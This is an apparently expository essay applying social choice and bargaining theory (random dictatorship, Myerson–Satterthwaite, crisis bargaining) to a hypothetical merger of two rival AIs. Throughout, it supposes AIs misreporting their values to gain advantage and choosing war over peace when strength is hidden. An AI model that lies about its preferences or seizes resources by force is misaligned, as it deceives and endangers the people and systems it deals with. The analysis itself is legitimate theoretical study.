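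Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that utility numbers are no more useful than rankings here, even though a lottery can respond to how strongly the parties feel. When there are at least three options, only random dictatorships meet the conditions given by Börgers and Smith (2014) in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*: every party has a dominant strategy for every possible utility function, an option that everyone ranks first is certain to win, and an option that everyone ranks last has no chance.

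Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, offered a simpler proof of Hylland's theorem that omitted the condition about last-ranked options. After a reader found a gap in the proof, they added the condition in an erratum (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2008) and said they didn't know whether the proof could work without it. The 2005 paper also showed that other rules become possible if unequal utilities must differ by at least some minimum amount. As that minimum shrinks towards zero, any sequence of such rules that converges approaches a random dictatorship.

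In the example, a 60–40 random dictatorship is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. The compromise would give them 0.8 and 0.7, but it cannot win because neither AI ranks it first. Gibbard used a case like this to prove that any strategy-proof rule that is efficient before the draw must have a fixed dictator. Dutta and colleagues give an extreme version in which a thousand voters each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which random dictatorship never selects.

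Tolerating some inefficiency does little to avoid random dictatorship. According to *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022), if a strategy-proof rule with three options gives at most a 10% chance to any option that everyone likes less than another, it must be at least 70% random dictatorship.

Two AIs might still accept the lottery, because the alternative is war. If A has a 60% chance of winning and war is as destructive as in the two-galaxy example, fighting is worth 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B. Both then gain from any lottery that gives A between a 30% and an 80% chance. The range is narrower if war is less destructive, and if war destroyed nothing, only a 60–40 lottery would leave neither AI worse off than fighting. The AIs can see that they would gain without revealing anything about their values, but they still have to agree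 roughly on the odds of victory.

The loser may also keep something if the winner's goal is limited. Gibbard points out that when a dictator has several equally good options, a second party can choose among them without giving anyone a reason to lie. An AI that needs only a fixed amount of matter could leave the rest to the other AI and still fully achieve its goal.

### Honesty on average

In *Efficient compromising*, Börgers and Postl (2009) applied the weaker Bayesian condition to a problem with the same structure as the example. Two partners are choosing a restaurant. One prefers Italian to English to Chinese food, and the other has the reverse ranking. Both know these rankings, but neither knows how much the other likes the English restaurant, which is the compromise. They assumed that these two values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which covers the whole range from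 0 to 1. They proved that no rule that maximises a weighted sum of the partners' utilities is Bayesian incentive compatible.

When the weights are unequal, the party with the lower weight never gets its favourite outcome, so it loses nothing by exaggerating how much it likes the compromise.

With equal weights, the rule can make a party give up some chance of its favourite goal in exchange for the compromise. Suppose the compromise is worth *a* to A and *b* to B, and that whenever the rule rejects it, the rule gives A's goal a probability of 1 − *b* and B's goal a probability of 1 − *a*. A then chooses between the compromise, worth *a*, and a lottery worth 1 − *b*. It prefers the compromise exactly when *a* + *b* is more than 1, which is also when the compromise has the highest total value. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both parties. But if *a* and *b* are both 0.3, the two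 probabilities add up to 1.4, which is impossible. Börgers and Postl proved that any honest and efficient rule would need the same average probabilities as this one, so no such rule can exist.

With equal weights and every value of the compromise equally likely, the best rule that gives neither party a reason to lie still loses only about 0.015% of the total utility that full efficiency would give. Börgers and Postl computed the loss for 100 different distributions, and it was always below 0.025%. These figures assume that the parties can't refuse to take part. If each party must expect to do at least as well as it would from a fair coin toss between their two favourite options, the 0.015% loss rises to about 2.23%. Two AIs that can refuse to merge are closer to this second case, and they may negotiate unequal weights.

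Kikuchi and Koriyama's *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) extended the impossibility to any number of parties and options. A weighted-sum rule is Bayesian incentive compatible only if one party has all the weight. Otherwise, some party with no more than half the weight gains by reporting 1 for its best option and 0 for its worst, even if its true values are less extreme. The result allows any correlation between the parties' values, although correlation can sometimes restore efficiency when the parties can pay each other money. The theorem assumes that every combination of utilities is possible, so it doesn't cover an AI that can rule some out with certainty.

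### Voting on a fixed draft

The exception for two outcomes suggests a more practical way to reach a compromise. Suppose A and B limit the choice in advance to the compromise and a 60–40 lottery between A's goal and B's goal. They adopt the compromise only if both vote for it. Each AI then does best to vote honestly, whatever the other does. In the example, both vote for the compromise because it is worth 0.8 to A and 0.7 to B, while the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B.

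This is consistent with Hylland's theorem because the rule fails one of the theorem's conditions. Even if both AIs wanted A's goal, the rule couldn't choose it for certain. The AIs lose little by accepting this defect when their goals plainly conflict.

The rule does worse when the draft suits one side much better than the other. Suppose the compromise is worth 0.5 to A and 0.95 to B. A votes against it, and the lottery gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. A different lottery, with a 20% chance of A's goal and an 80% chance of the compromise, would also give A 0.6 but give B 0.76. To find this lottery, the AIs would have to reveal how much they value the compromise, and A would again have a reason to understate it. The same problem arises if they use their reports to choose among several drafts.

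Börgers and Smith analysed a more flexible version of random dictatorship. Each party ranks the options and lists the ones it finds acceptable. A randomly chosen dictator then picks from the options where the lists overlap, or from all the options if they don't overlap. A party that lists only its favourite always does at least as well as under plain random dictatorship, and in some equilibria parties expect to do better.

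But what a party should accept now depends on its beliefs about the other. Suppose A secretly likes the compromise best. If B knew this, B would refuse to list the compromise, because the 60–40 lottery would then be between the compromise and B's own goal, and that lottery is worth 0.82 to B. So A has a reason to pretend its favourite is something else. B may also accept the compromise and later learn that it would have done better to refuse. Börgers and Smith proved, under a mild consistency condition, that no rule can improve on random dictatorship for every combination of types once those types are known.

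Groups of three or more AIs can also use a rule studied in Lederer (2025), *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*. The rule adopts an objective outright if all but one party rank it first, and otherwise uses an equal-odds random dictatorship. It cannot work with two parties because it would have to adopt both favourites whenever they differ. A party does best by reporting honestly if its second choice is worth no more than half as much as its favourite, on a scale where its worst option is worth 0. For parties that are nearly indifferent between their top two options, Lederer proved that no strategy-proof and efficient rule can be much more decisive than random dictatorship.

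### Disputes along a single line

The remaining premise is that the parties might have any preferences. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out what is possible when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each party has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The parties can then report their favourite points and adopt the median of those reports combined with some fixed ballots, often called phantom voters. With two parties, there is one phantom. If it lies between the two favourites, it is the median, and neither party can move the result closer to its own favourite by exaggerating.

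If the AIs use a median rule to settle a dispute over A's weight, a number between 0 and 1, the rule returns the phantom, which they chose in advance. A always wants a weight of 1 and B always wants 0, and the median of 0, 1 and the phantom is the phantom. The uniform-phantom rule, one of those covered in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021), would set the phantom at one half. Even then, the successor needs to know the AIs' utilities before it can apply the weights, and A can still lie about its own.

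It works better to apply the median to the objectives themselves. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved versions of Moulin's results for any set of points on a line. Three points are enough here, with the compromise between A's goal and B's goal, provided that neither AI ranks the compromise last. If the phantom vote is for the compromise, the median is the compromise unless both AIs favour the same extreme. In the example, the AIs get 0.8 and 0.7, and neither has any reason to lie.

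This works because the rule ignores how strongly the AIs prefer one option to another. If the compromise were worth only 0.1 to A, the rule would still choose it, and A would rather fight a war worth 0.3. The rule also needs the options to lie on a line, and joint objectives can differ in many ways at once. Dutta and colleagues report that random dictatorship is again the only possibility when the options fill a region of two or more dimensions, even if each party has a single peak. Medians may be more useful after the main deal, for settling details on which each AI might have a moderate favourite, such as how much the successor should spend on defence.

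### When the best lie is hard to find

A rule that can be manipulated in principle might still be safe in practice if nobody can work out which lie to tell. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested in 1989 that computational complexity could provide this protection. For some voting rules, finding a successful lie is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Lecture slides by Shah list the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, as one of these rules. Simpler rules such as plurality voting lack this protection.

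NP-hardness also describes only the worst case. Shah notes that many of these rules are easy to manipulate when the number of options is fixed, and that for many rules, fast algorithms can find a successful lie in almost all cases. A merger between two AIs is especially easy to manipulate. Under the 60–40 weighted sum, A doesn't have to search for its best lie, because it is always to report 0 for everything except its own goal, however many objectives there are and whatever B reports.

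Where finding a lie does take effort, the party with more computation has the advantage. Lederer objects similarly to manipulable voting rules in general, because they reward voters for studying each other's preferences and looking for the best lie, and voters have unequal resources for doing so. In a merger between unequal AIs, a moderately difficult problem could stop the weaker one from lying but not the stronger one.

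## The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem: two parties, one contested asset

People often settle a dispute over something indivisible by letting one side have it and compensating the other. The parties in Hurwicz's theorem have no money for this, and those in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can only choose from a list. Both theorems also require honesty to be each party's best strategy whatever the others report. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) allowed the parties to pay each other and required honesty to be best only on average. They proved that even then, no mechanism can be both efficient and voluntary without an outside subsidy.

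### The model

A seller owns one indivisible object, and a buyer may value it more than the seller does. In a merger, the object could be control of a star. A holds the star now, and the successor will devote it to either A's goal or B's. Energy can serve as money if both AIs have plenty of it and each values every unit equally. A's value for the star, *v*₁, is the least energy A would accept for it. B's value, *v*₂, is the most energy B would give for it.

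Each AI knows its own value and treats the other's as a random draw. A's value lies between *a*₁ and *b*₁, and B's between *a*₂ and *b*₂. *F*₁(*t*) is the probability that A's value is below *t*, and *f*₁ is the corresponding density. *F*₂ and *f*₂ are defined the same way for B. The two draws are independent, and every value in each interval is possible. The intervals overlap, so an outsider can't tell in advance which AI values the star more. If either AI refuses the deal, A keeps the star, B keeps its energy, and both gain 0.

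In this model, the AIs can easily settle the weights in the joint utility function. Unless one side is to lose everything, the two utilities, measured in energy, must count equally, because a successor that counted A's energy for even slightly more than B's would give A all the energy. With equal weights, the successor gives the star to whichever AI values it more. The AIs still have to agree on how much energy to exchange for the star, which the joint utility function doesn't determine because moving a unit of energy from B to A leaves the total unchanged.

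An ex post efficient mechanism transfers the star whenever *v*₂ is greater than *v*₁, and never when *v*₂ is smaller. Ordinary haggling doesn't achieve this. If A makes a single final offer, for example, it will ask for more than *v*₁, and the deal will fail whenever *v*₂ lies between *v*₁ and the asking price. By the revelation principle, a proof that no mechanism can do better only has to cover those in which both AIs report their values and honesty is an equilibrium.

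### Pretending to be a hard bargainer

Myerson gave a simple example in his Nobel lecture. Applied to the star, A's value is either 0 or 80, and B's is either 20 or 100, with all four combinations equally likely. Myerson calls a party weak if it would accept a wide range of prices and strong otherwise, so A is weak if its value is 0, and B is weak if its value is 100. The star should change hands unless both parties are strong.

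Suppose a mediator sets the price halfway between the two reported values, and B is honest. If a weak A admits it is weak, it gets 10 from a strong B and 50 from a weak one, for an average of 30. If it claims to be strong, it gets nothing from a strong B and 90 from a weak one, for an average of 45, so it lies.

Other prices don't solve the problem. In an efficient mechanism, a strong A sells the star whenever B is weak, which is half the time, and must receive at least 80 per sale on average. A weak A could claim to be strong and collect the same payments for a star it doesn't value at all, so it must expect at least 40 on average from being honest. A weak B must also expect at least 40 from being honest, because by claiming to be strong it could get the star half the time for 20 or less.

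Since each AI is weak half the time, the two together must receive at least 20 + 20 = 40 on average. But the transfer creates 100 when both are weak, 20 when only one is, and nothing when both are strong, which averages 35. The mediator would have to supply the missing 5 units of energy.

### From honesty to a shortfall

The same accounting works when the values vary continuously. Let *P*₁(*v*) be the chance that A gives up the star after reporting *v*, averaged over B's possible values, and let *U*₁(*v*) be A's average gain when its value is *v* and it reports honestly.

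Suppose an A with value *v* claims a higher value, *v*′. It gets the same payments, and the same chance of selling, as an honest A with value *v*′, but what it gives up in a sale is worth *v*′ − *v* less. Honesty is best for it only if

*U*₁(*v*) ≥ *U*₁(*v*′) + (*v*′ − *v*)*P*₁(*v*′)

An A with value *v*′ must also have no reason to claim *v*, so

*U*₁(*v*′) ≥ *U*₁(*v*) − (*v*′ − *v*)*P*₁(*v*)

Together, these conditions put the difference *U*₁(*v*) − *U*₁(*v*′) between (*v*′ − *v*)*P*₁(*v*′) and (*v*′ − *v*)*P*₁(*v*). This means that an A with a higher value can't have a higher chance of selling. As *v*′ approaches *v*, the two bounds converge, so A's average gain must fall at the rate *P*₁ as its value rises. By the same argument, B's average gain must rise at the rate *P*₂, its chance of getting the star. Adding up these changes gives

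*U*₁(*v*₁) = *U*₁(*b*₁) + ∫ *P*₁(*t*) d*t*, from *v*₁ to *b*₁

*U*₂(*v*₂) = *U*₂(*a*₂) + ∫ *P*₂(*t*) d*t*, from *a*₂ to *v*₂

The worst-off A is the one that values the star most, and the worst-off B is the one that values it least. The integrals are *information rents*, the extra amounts that the other types must receive so that they don't imitate their neighbours. Prices don't appear in the integrals, so the rule for who gets the star determines every type's average gain, apart from one constant for each AI.

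Without a subsidy, the average gains of the two AIs must add up to the average gain from transferring the star, because A receives exactly the energy that B pays. Let *p*(*v*₁, *v*₂) be the probability that the mechanism transfers the star. Substituting the two formulas and rearranging gives the main equation of the 1983 paper:

*U*₁(*b*₁) + *U*₂(*a*₂) = the average, over all pairs of values, of { [*v*₂ − (1 − *F*₂(*v*₂))/*f*₂(*v*₂)] − [*v*₁ + *F*₁(*v*₁)/*f*₁(*v*₁)] } × *p*(*v*₁, *v*₂)

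The square brackets contain the parties' *virtual values*. Raising the chance that an A with value *v* sells also raises the rent due to every A with a lower value, a fraction *F*₁(*v*) of possible As. A's virtual value is A's value plus this extra rent, and B's is B's value minus the corresponding rent.

Participation is voluntary only if neither term on the left is negative, so the average on the right can't be negative either. Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved that if a transfer rule passes this test, and *P*₁ never rises and *P*₂ never falls as the values increase, some set of payments makes the rule both honest and voluntary.

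The efficient rule fails the test. Under this rule, if A's value is *t*, A sells when B's value is higher, so *P*₁(*t*) = 1 − *F*₂(*t*). If B's value is *t*, B buys when A's value is lower, so *P*₂(*t*) = *F*₁(*t*). So A's rent, averaged over A's possible values, is the integral of *F*₁(*t*)(1 − *F*₂(*t*)) from *a*₁ to *b*₁, and B's is the integral of the same expression from *a*₂ to *b*₂.

The total gain from efficient trade is an integral of this expression too. *F*₁(*t*)(1 − *F*₂(*t*)) is the probability that *t* lies above A's value and below B's, and adding this up over every *t* gives the average amount by which B's value exceeds A's when the star changes hands, counting the other cases as zero. The two rents therefore use up all the gains and count those in the overlap of the intervals twice. The worst-off types have to make up the difference:

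*U*₁(*b*₁) + *U*₂(*a*₂) = −∫ (1 − *F*₂(*t*))*F*₁(*t*) d*t*, from *a*₂ to *b*₁

The integral is positive whenever the intervals overlap, so at least one of the worst-off types expects to lose by taking part, which proves the theorem. The integral is also the smallest subsidy that would make an efficient, honest and voluntary mechanism possible. If the highest possible *v*₁ is below the lowest possible *v*₂, any fixed price between them meets all three conditions without a subsidy.

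### Values spread evenly from 0 to 1

Suppose that each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then *F*₁(*t*) and *F*₂(*t*) both equal *t*, and the subsidy is

∫ *t*(1 − *t*) d*t*, from 0 to 1 = 1/6

Half the time, B values the star more than A does, and the difference in those cases averages 1/3, so efficient trade creates an expected gain of 1/6. The subsidy would have to be as large as that gain.

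The virtual values lead to the same conclusion. B's is 2*v*₂ − 1 and A's is 2*v*₁, so the test requires B's value to exceed A's by at least 1/2 on average when the star changes hands. Under efficient trade, the average difference is only 1/3.

An A with a value of 0.4 faces a B with a higher value 60% of the time, and the average difference in those cases is 0.3. Dealing with this A therefore creates an average gain of 0.18, which equals its rent, (1 − 0.4)²/2. The rent also equals the average gain for every other type of A and every type of B. Each AI must therefore receive the entire gain that its participation creates, but both create the same gain, and the mechanism can hand it out only once.

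A third AI could pay the subsidy if it cared enough about who got the star, but if the two AIs owned everything between them, no one else could pay it. A third party that wanted a profit would prevent more of the worthwhile transfers. Myerson and Satterthwaite analyzed the case where the two sides can trade only through a broker. In this example, the broker maximizes its profit by transferring the star only when it is worth at least 1/2 more to B than to A.

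### Why honesty costs so much

An AI that exaggerates how much it values the asset risks losing only deals that would have gained it little, and it gets a better price on the rest. Suppose the price is halfway between the two reports, B is honest, and A's value is 0.4. If A claims 0.6, it loses its sales to every B with a value between 0.4 and 0.6, which lowers its expected profit by 0.01. But it gets an extra 0.1 on each remaining sale, which raises its expected profit by 0.04.

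A mechanism can remove this temptation by making the price A receives independent of A's own report. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism pays A the value that B reports, which is the highest price A could have asked for without losing the sale. It charges B the value that A reports, which is the lowest price B could have offered and still bought the star. Neither AI can then gain by lying, whatever the other reports. But if the star is worth 0.4 to A and 0.7 to B, A receives 0.7 and B pays 0.4, so the mechanism is short by 0.3, the full gain from the transfer.

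In *When Walras meets Vickrey*, Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2022) state the general rule that when both values can lie anywhere in the same interval, the shortfall on each efficient trade equals the difference between the two values. Because the values are private, the mechanism needs two prices, one equal to each value, whereas any single price between them would be enough if they were public.

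Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, proved that a generalised version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism brings in the most revenue, or loses the least, of all efficient, honest and voluntary mechanisms. So the parties can combine these three properties with a balanced budget only if this mechanism at least breaks even on average. This gives a shorter proof of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

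Krishna and Perry's test also covers parties whose private information doesn't reduce to one number, and parties whose payoff from refusing depends on their type. Both conditions seem likely for two AIs with complicated goals and hidden arsenals. The test still requires payoffs that are linear in money and types that are independent, and it doesn't imply that every such bargain fails.

It may not help if each side owns something the other wants. In an example from Delacrétaz and colleagues, Leon owns a rare book, which he values at 5, and William owns a stamp collection, which he values at 2. Leon values the stamps at 7 and William values the book at 3, but neither wants both items. A swap would raise the total value from 7 to 10. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism pays Leon 1 and William 2. These payments equal the whole gain from the swap, and the money again has to come from outside.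 More generally, Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that this mechanism never runs a surplus if market-clearing prices exist and each party might turn out to have values that make trading pointless.

Larger markets have a remedy that never needs a subsidy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a mechanism that Preston McAfee proposed in 1992, which cancels the least valuable trade if necessary and uses the excluded bids to set prices for the others. It gives traders no incentive to misreport their values. With one buyer and one seller, however, the least valuable trade is the only one, so cancelling it leaves no trade at all.

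The theorem bears on a common view of bargaining that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that without transaction costs, people would trade their way to efficiency regardless of who owned what at the start. Myerson regards the incentive to misreport as itself a source of transaction costs, so superintelligences might not always reach efficient deals, even if they can communicate and calculate with almost no effort.

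### Related results on honesty and efficiency

Vickrey had shown in 1961 that no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, always reach an efficient outcome, and do without a subsidy. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found in 1979 that an efficient mechanism can balance its budget if honesty only has to be best on average. In their mechanism, each party receives the average benefit that its report brings to the other, which the other pays. But some types then expect to do worse than if they had refused, so the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes that the mechanism is feasible only if participation is mandatory. In the example with values from 0 to 1, even if B also pays A the largest fixed sum that no type of B would refuse, any A that values the star at more than about 0.42 would do better to stay out. Two AIs that insist on honesty, voluntary participation and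 a balanced budget must therefore give up some worthwhile trades. However, Liu, Qin and colleagues proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) that the best such mechanism always captures at least half of the possible gains.

### Parties that mispredict each other

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that the AIs play an equilibrium, in which each correctly predicts how the other's messages depend on its type. Two AIs built by different civilisations, or even by different companies, might mispredict each other. Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, found that for many theories of behaviour, such mistakes could not make efficient trade possible.

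Rubbini's result is about *full implementation*, which means that every way of playing that a theory of behaviour allows must lead to the intended outcome. For a broad class of theories, which Rubbini calls weakly solution-consistent, full implementation of a single rule still requires the rule to be Bayesian incentive compatible. Efficient trade is then impossible for the same reason as before. The class includes:

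- Bayesian equilibrium, the standard theory.
- Interim correlated rationalisability, which allows any strategy that is a best reply to some belief about a counterpart who reasons in the same way.
- Cursed equilibrium, in which each party underestimates how much the other's actions reveal about its private information. Here the result requires that each party's value depend only on its own information.
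- Level-*k* reasoning, if some players reason at level 2. A level-1 player gives the best reply to a naive counterpart, and a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 player.

The level-*k* case shows why wrong predictions often don't help. Suppose A reasons at level 2 and therefore expects B to reason at level 1. If the protocol produces the efficient outcome when A meets such a B, A can send the messages any other type of A would send and get what that type would get. A will stick to its own messages only if imitating another type wouldn't benefit it, which is the honesty condition again.

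The argument fails if both players reason at level 1. Each then wrongly expects the other to be naive, and the designer can exploit the mistake. Rubbini attributes this exception to Vincent Crawford. It seems of little use to superintelligences, since each would have to assume the other can't think strategically.

Terri Kneeland identified another exception, which is harder to dismiss. It arises when the designer accepts any outcome from a set instead of aiming for a single one. Two AIs might well accept several prices, as long as the star goes to the one that values it more. But this exception also depends on the AIs making mistaken predictions. If both predict correctly, the original theorem applies to every price rule.

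Rubbini's result concerns full implementation, which requires a protocol to be efficient under all the behaviour that a theory allows. The result does not rule out a protocol that is efficient under only some of that behaviour, but the parties would need a reason to expect that behaviour and not the rest.

### What the proof assumes

Each premise in the table serves a specific purpose in the proof. If any of them doesn't hold for two AIs, the theorem may not apply to their merger.

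| Premise | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| There are only two parties | No other trades are available to help set the price |
| A owns the whole of a single, indivisible asset | The worst-off types are the A that values the asset most and the B that values it least |
| Both parties value money linearly and have enough of it | A's receipts cancel B's payments when the gains are added up |
| Each party's value depends only on its own information | Nothing that A learns about B changes what the asset is worth to A |
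| The two values are independent | A type that lies has the same expectations about the other party as the type it imitates |
| Every value in each interval is possible, and the intervals overlap | Each type has close neighbours to imitate, and the shortfall is greater than zero |
| Both parties know the probabilities and play an equilibrium | Each can work out what any report would bring it on average |
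| Each party knows its own value before deciding whether to take part | The deal must be acceptable to every type, not just to the average one |
| After a refusal, each party keeps what it has | Every type measures its gain from the same baseline of zero |
| No outsider pays a subsidy | The parties' gains can't exceed what the transfer creates |
| The parties' values stay fixed | Each type judges a lie by the same values that it judges honesty by |
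| Nobody can prove its value | Any type can send the messages that another type would send |
| The mechanism is binding and costs nothing to run | The mediator carries out the agreed rule even after learning both values |

The impossibility result depends on some of these premises. For example, full efficiency is possible if each party's value must be one of two suitably chosen numbers, or if the parties start as equal co-owners and their values are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

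The theorem can also hold for a divisible asset. If the asset were a stock of fuel instead of a star, *p* could stand for the share of the fuel that changes hands, and the same proof would work as long as each party valued every unit equally. The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that the theorem can fail when quantities are continuous, but this requires the value of a unit to depend on how much a party already has.

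A merger would also involve many assets at once. Figueroa (2026) points out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that this is normal in human negotiations, such as those over patent portfolios with overlapping technologies or international agreements that cover several connected issues. Krishna and Perry's test applies to such bundles if utility is linear in money and types are independent, but the parties would have to calculate the surplus or deficit for their own case.

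According to lecture slides from Ohio State University, the theorem's model implicitly assumes that neither party can prove how much it values the asset. This assumption may fail if the AIs can inspect each other's source code.

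## Hidden strength: when refusing the merger means war

In the Myerson–Satterthwaite model, an AI that refuses the deal keeps what it has. Two rivals, A and B, have no such guarantee if refusing the merger means a war over everything. What A gets by refusing then depends on B's strength as well as its own, and A knows only its own.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies only when there is some doubt about whether a trade is worthwhile. But when strength is hidden, two AIs may be unable to guarantee a deal even if both know that peace would leave more to share than war.

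### Why rational parties fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) begins with the puzzle of why states fight at all, since war is costly and, whatever its outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand. Suppose two states dispute $100, each would win a war half the time, and fighting would cost each of them $20. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A *c*₁ and B *c*₂ as fractions of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂.

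This bargaining range exists as long as neither side likes risk for its own sake and the prize is divisible. AIs that merge can make any prize divisible by drawing lots for it, so a "share" here means an expected share.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit to a deal that one of them would later want to break.

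Private information alone doesn't explain war, because both sides would gain by pooling what they know. They fail to do so because neither can believe what the other says. Fearon analysed a game in which B announces how hard it would fight, A makes a demand, and B either gives in or goes to war. If B can announce anything without penalty and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces. If some announcement earned a milder demand, B would make it however hard it would really fight. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing, because a state unwilling to fight would hesitate to do it, but it also makes war more likely.

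### Hidden costs are easier to deal with

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, used the revelation principle to find which of these problems depend on how the parties bargain. They found that hidden costs of war and hidden strength have very different effects.

Suppose both AIs know that A would win a war 60% of the time, but A doesn't know whether B's losses from fighting would be 0.05 or 0.25 of the prize, which are equally likely. A's own losses would be 0.05. If A can make a single final demand, it can ask for just under 0.65, which B will always accept, or just under 0.85, which B will accept only if its losses from fighting would be high. A chooses the larger demand because it is worth about 0.70 to A on average, even though it leads to war half the time.

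The AIs could avoid this war by splitting the prize 60–40, to match the known odds. Neither could then gain by fighting, however low its costs. Fey and Ramsay proved that some procedure that guarantees peace always exists when only the costs are private. They also proved that every such procedure must give an AI the same expected share whatever its costs, so if an AI with low costs can expect a larger share than one with high costs, there must be some chance of war.

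The 60–40 merger therefore survives ignorance about how much each side would lose in a war. It depends on both sides knowing the 60.

### Strong and weak AIs

Now suppose that each AI is either strong or weak, with equal probability, independently of the other. Each knows its own strength and can't prove it. Two equally strong AIs would each win half the time, and a strong AI would beat a weak one 80% of the time. War destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the winner takes the rest.

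If peace is certain, an AI's report can affect its share, but its actual strength can't. A weak AI and a strong AI would therefore both choose whichever report brings the larger expected share, so honesty is an equilibrium only if both types expect the same share. The two AIs' expected shares add up to 1, so at least one AI expects no more than 0.5, even when it is strong.

A strong AI would win half the time against a strong opponent and 80% of the time against a weak one, which averages 65%, so war is worth 0.65(1 − *d*) to it. Both AIs will always accept peace only if this is at most 0.5, so *d* must be at least 3/13, or about 23%. If war would destroy less than that, no protocol can guarantee peace.

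The two AIs' real chances of winning always add up to 100%. But each strong AI expects to win 65% of the time, so when both are strong, their expectations add up to 130%. Hidden costs don't create this problem, because the AIs agree on the odds.

A strong AI that can attack alone doesn't need to wait for its opponent's decision. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that the opponent's decision matters if war requires both sides' consent. An opponent that is also willing to fight is probably strong too, which should make the AI more cautious. Their earlier model of two optimistic opponents has no war in any equilibrium.

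### The general results

Bester and Wärneryd (2006) proved the general version in *Conflict and the Social Contract*. They assume that the parties are risk-neutral, that their strengths are independent, and that being stronger always improves a party's chance of winning. The threshold depends on *S*, the sum of the expected chances of winning for the strongest possible type of each party. Peace can be guaranteed exactly when war leaves no more than 1/*S* of the prize. In the example, *S* is 1.3.

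Since *S* is between 1 and 2, the threshold for destruction lies between zero and one half. If war would destroy more than half the prize, everyone would accept an equal split. Whenever peace can be guaranteed, the parties can guarantee it with a fixed split that ignores their reports.

Bester and Wärneryd's result doesn't need the continuous range of types that Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed. It also has a counterintuitive consequence, which the example shows when the chance of being strong varies:

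| Chance that each AI is strong | How often a strong AI expects to win | Destruction needed to guarantee peace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 35% |
| 50% | 65% | 23% |
| 90% | 53% | 6% |

Peace is hardest to guarantee when strength is rare, because a strong AI then expects to face a weak opponent. Bester and Wärneryd compare this to the Roman maxim that those who want peace should prepare for war, though their model takes each side's strength as given and leaves out the cost of arming.

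Fey and Ramsay reached the same conclusion for wars with fixed, publicly known costs. Peace cannot be guaranteed if the two sides' costs add up to less than *S* − 1, which is 0.3 of the prize in the example. This threshold is higher than 23% because the two models count costs differently. A war that destroys a fraction *d* of the prize costs a strong AI 0.65*d* on average, so the costs that two strong AIs each expect add up to 1.3*d*. That total reaches 0.3 when *d* is 3/13, or about 23%.

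Their theorem covers any form of negotiation in which each side can reject the final terms and fight, after considering what it has learned from the talks. An outsider could still secure peace by adding to the prize. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, each strong AI would need 0.52 to accept peace, for a total of 1.04, so the outsider would have to add 0.04.

### When peace can't be certain

Failing to guarantee peace doesn't make war inevitable. Bester and Wärneryd also worked out how small the chance of war can be in the two-type case. If war destroys 20% of the prize, the best mechanism works like this:

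| Pair | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 1/4 | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | 1/2 | About 0.60 for the strong AI and 0.40 for the weak one |
| Both strong | 1/4 | War with probability 4/7, otherwise an equal split |

The overall chance of war is 1/7, or about 14%. A weak AI that claims to be strong gains about 0.10 when it meets another weak AI, because it gets 0.60 instead of 0.50. When it meets a strong AI, it loses the same amount on average, because it risks a war it would probably lose. The two effects cancel out, so it has no reason to lie. If the chance of war were any smaller, it would gain by lying.

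Whether a particular pair of strong AIs fights is therefore a matter of luck. Gartzke (1999) made a similar point about wars between states in *War Is in the Error Term*. He argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

War happens more often when it is less destructive. If it destroys less than a sixth of the prize, two strong AIs always fight, and a strong AI sometimes fights a weak one. As the destruction approaches zero, the chance of war approaches 3/4, and peace is certain only when both AIs are weak. With a continuous range of strengths, the chance of war approaches 1, although these wars destroy very little.

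More variety in strength can also make war more likely. Bester and Wärneryd computed an example with four equally likely levels of strength, in which the weakest type has less than a one-in-ten chance of beating any stronger type. If war destroys 20%, the best mechanism leads to war about 41% of the time. The chance of war also varies irregularly with strength. Two AIs at the second-lowest level always fight, while two at the level above fight only about 75% of the time.

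### What a mediator can add

The settlements in the two-type example need enforcement. Once a strong AI learns that its opponent is weak, it expects 0.64 from war, so it would rather fight than accept 0.60. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, showed that in this two-type model a mediator who can only suggest settlements can do as well as an arbitrator who can enforce them, provided that the mediator hears each side in private and keeps what it learns confidential.

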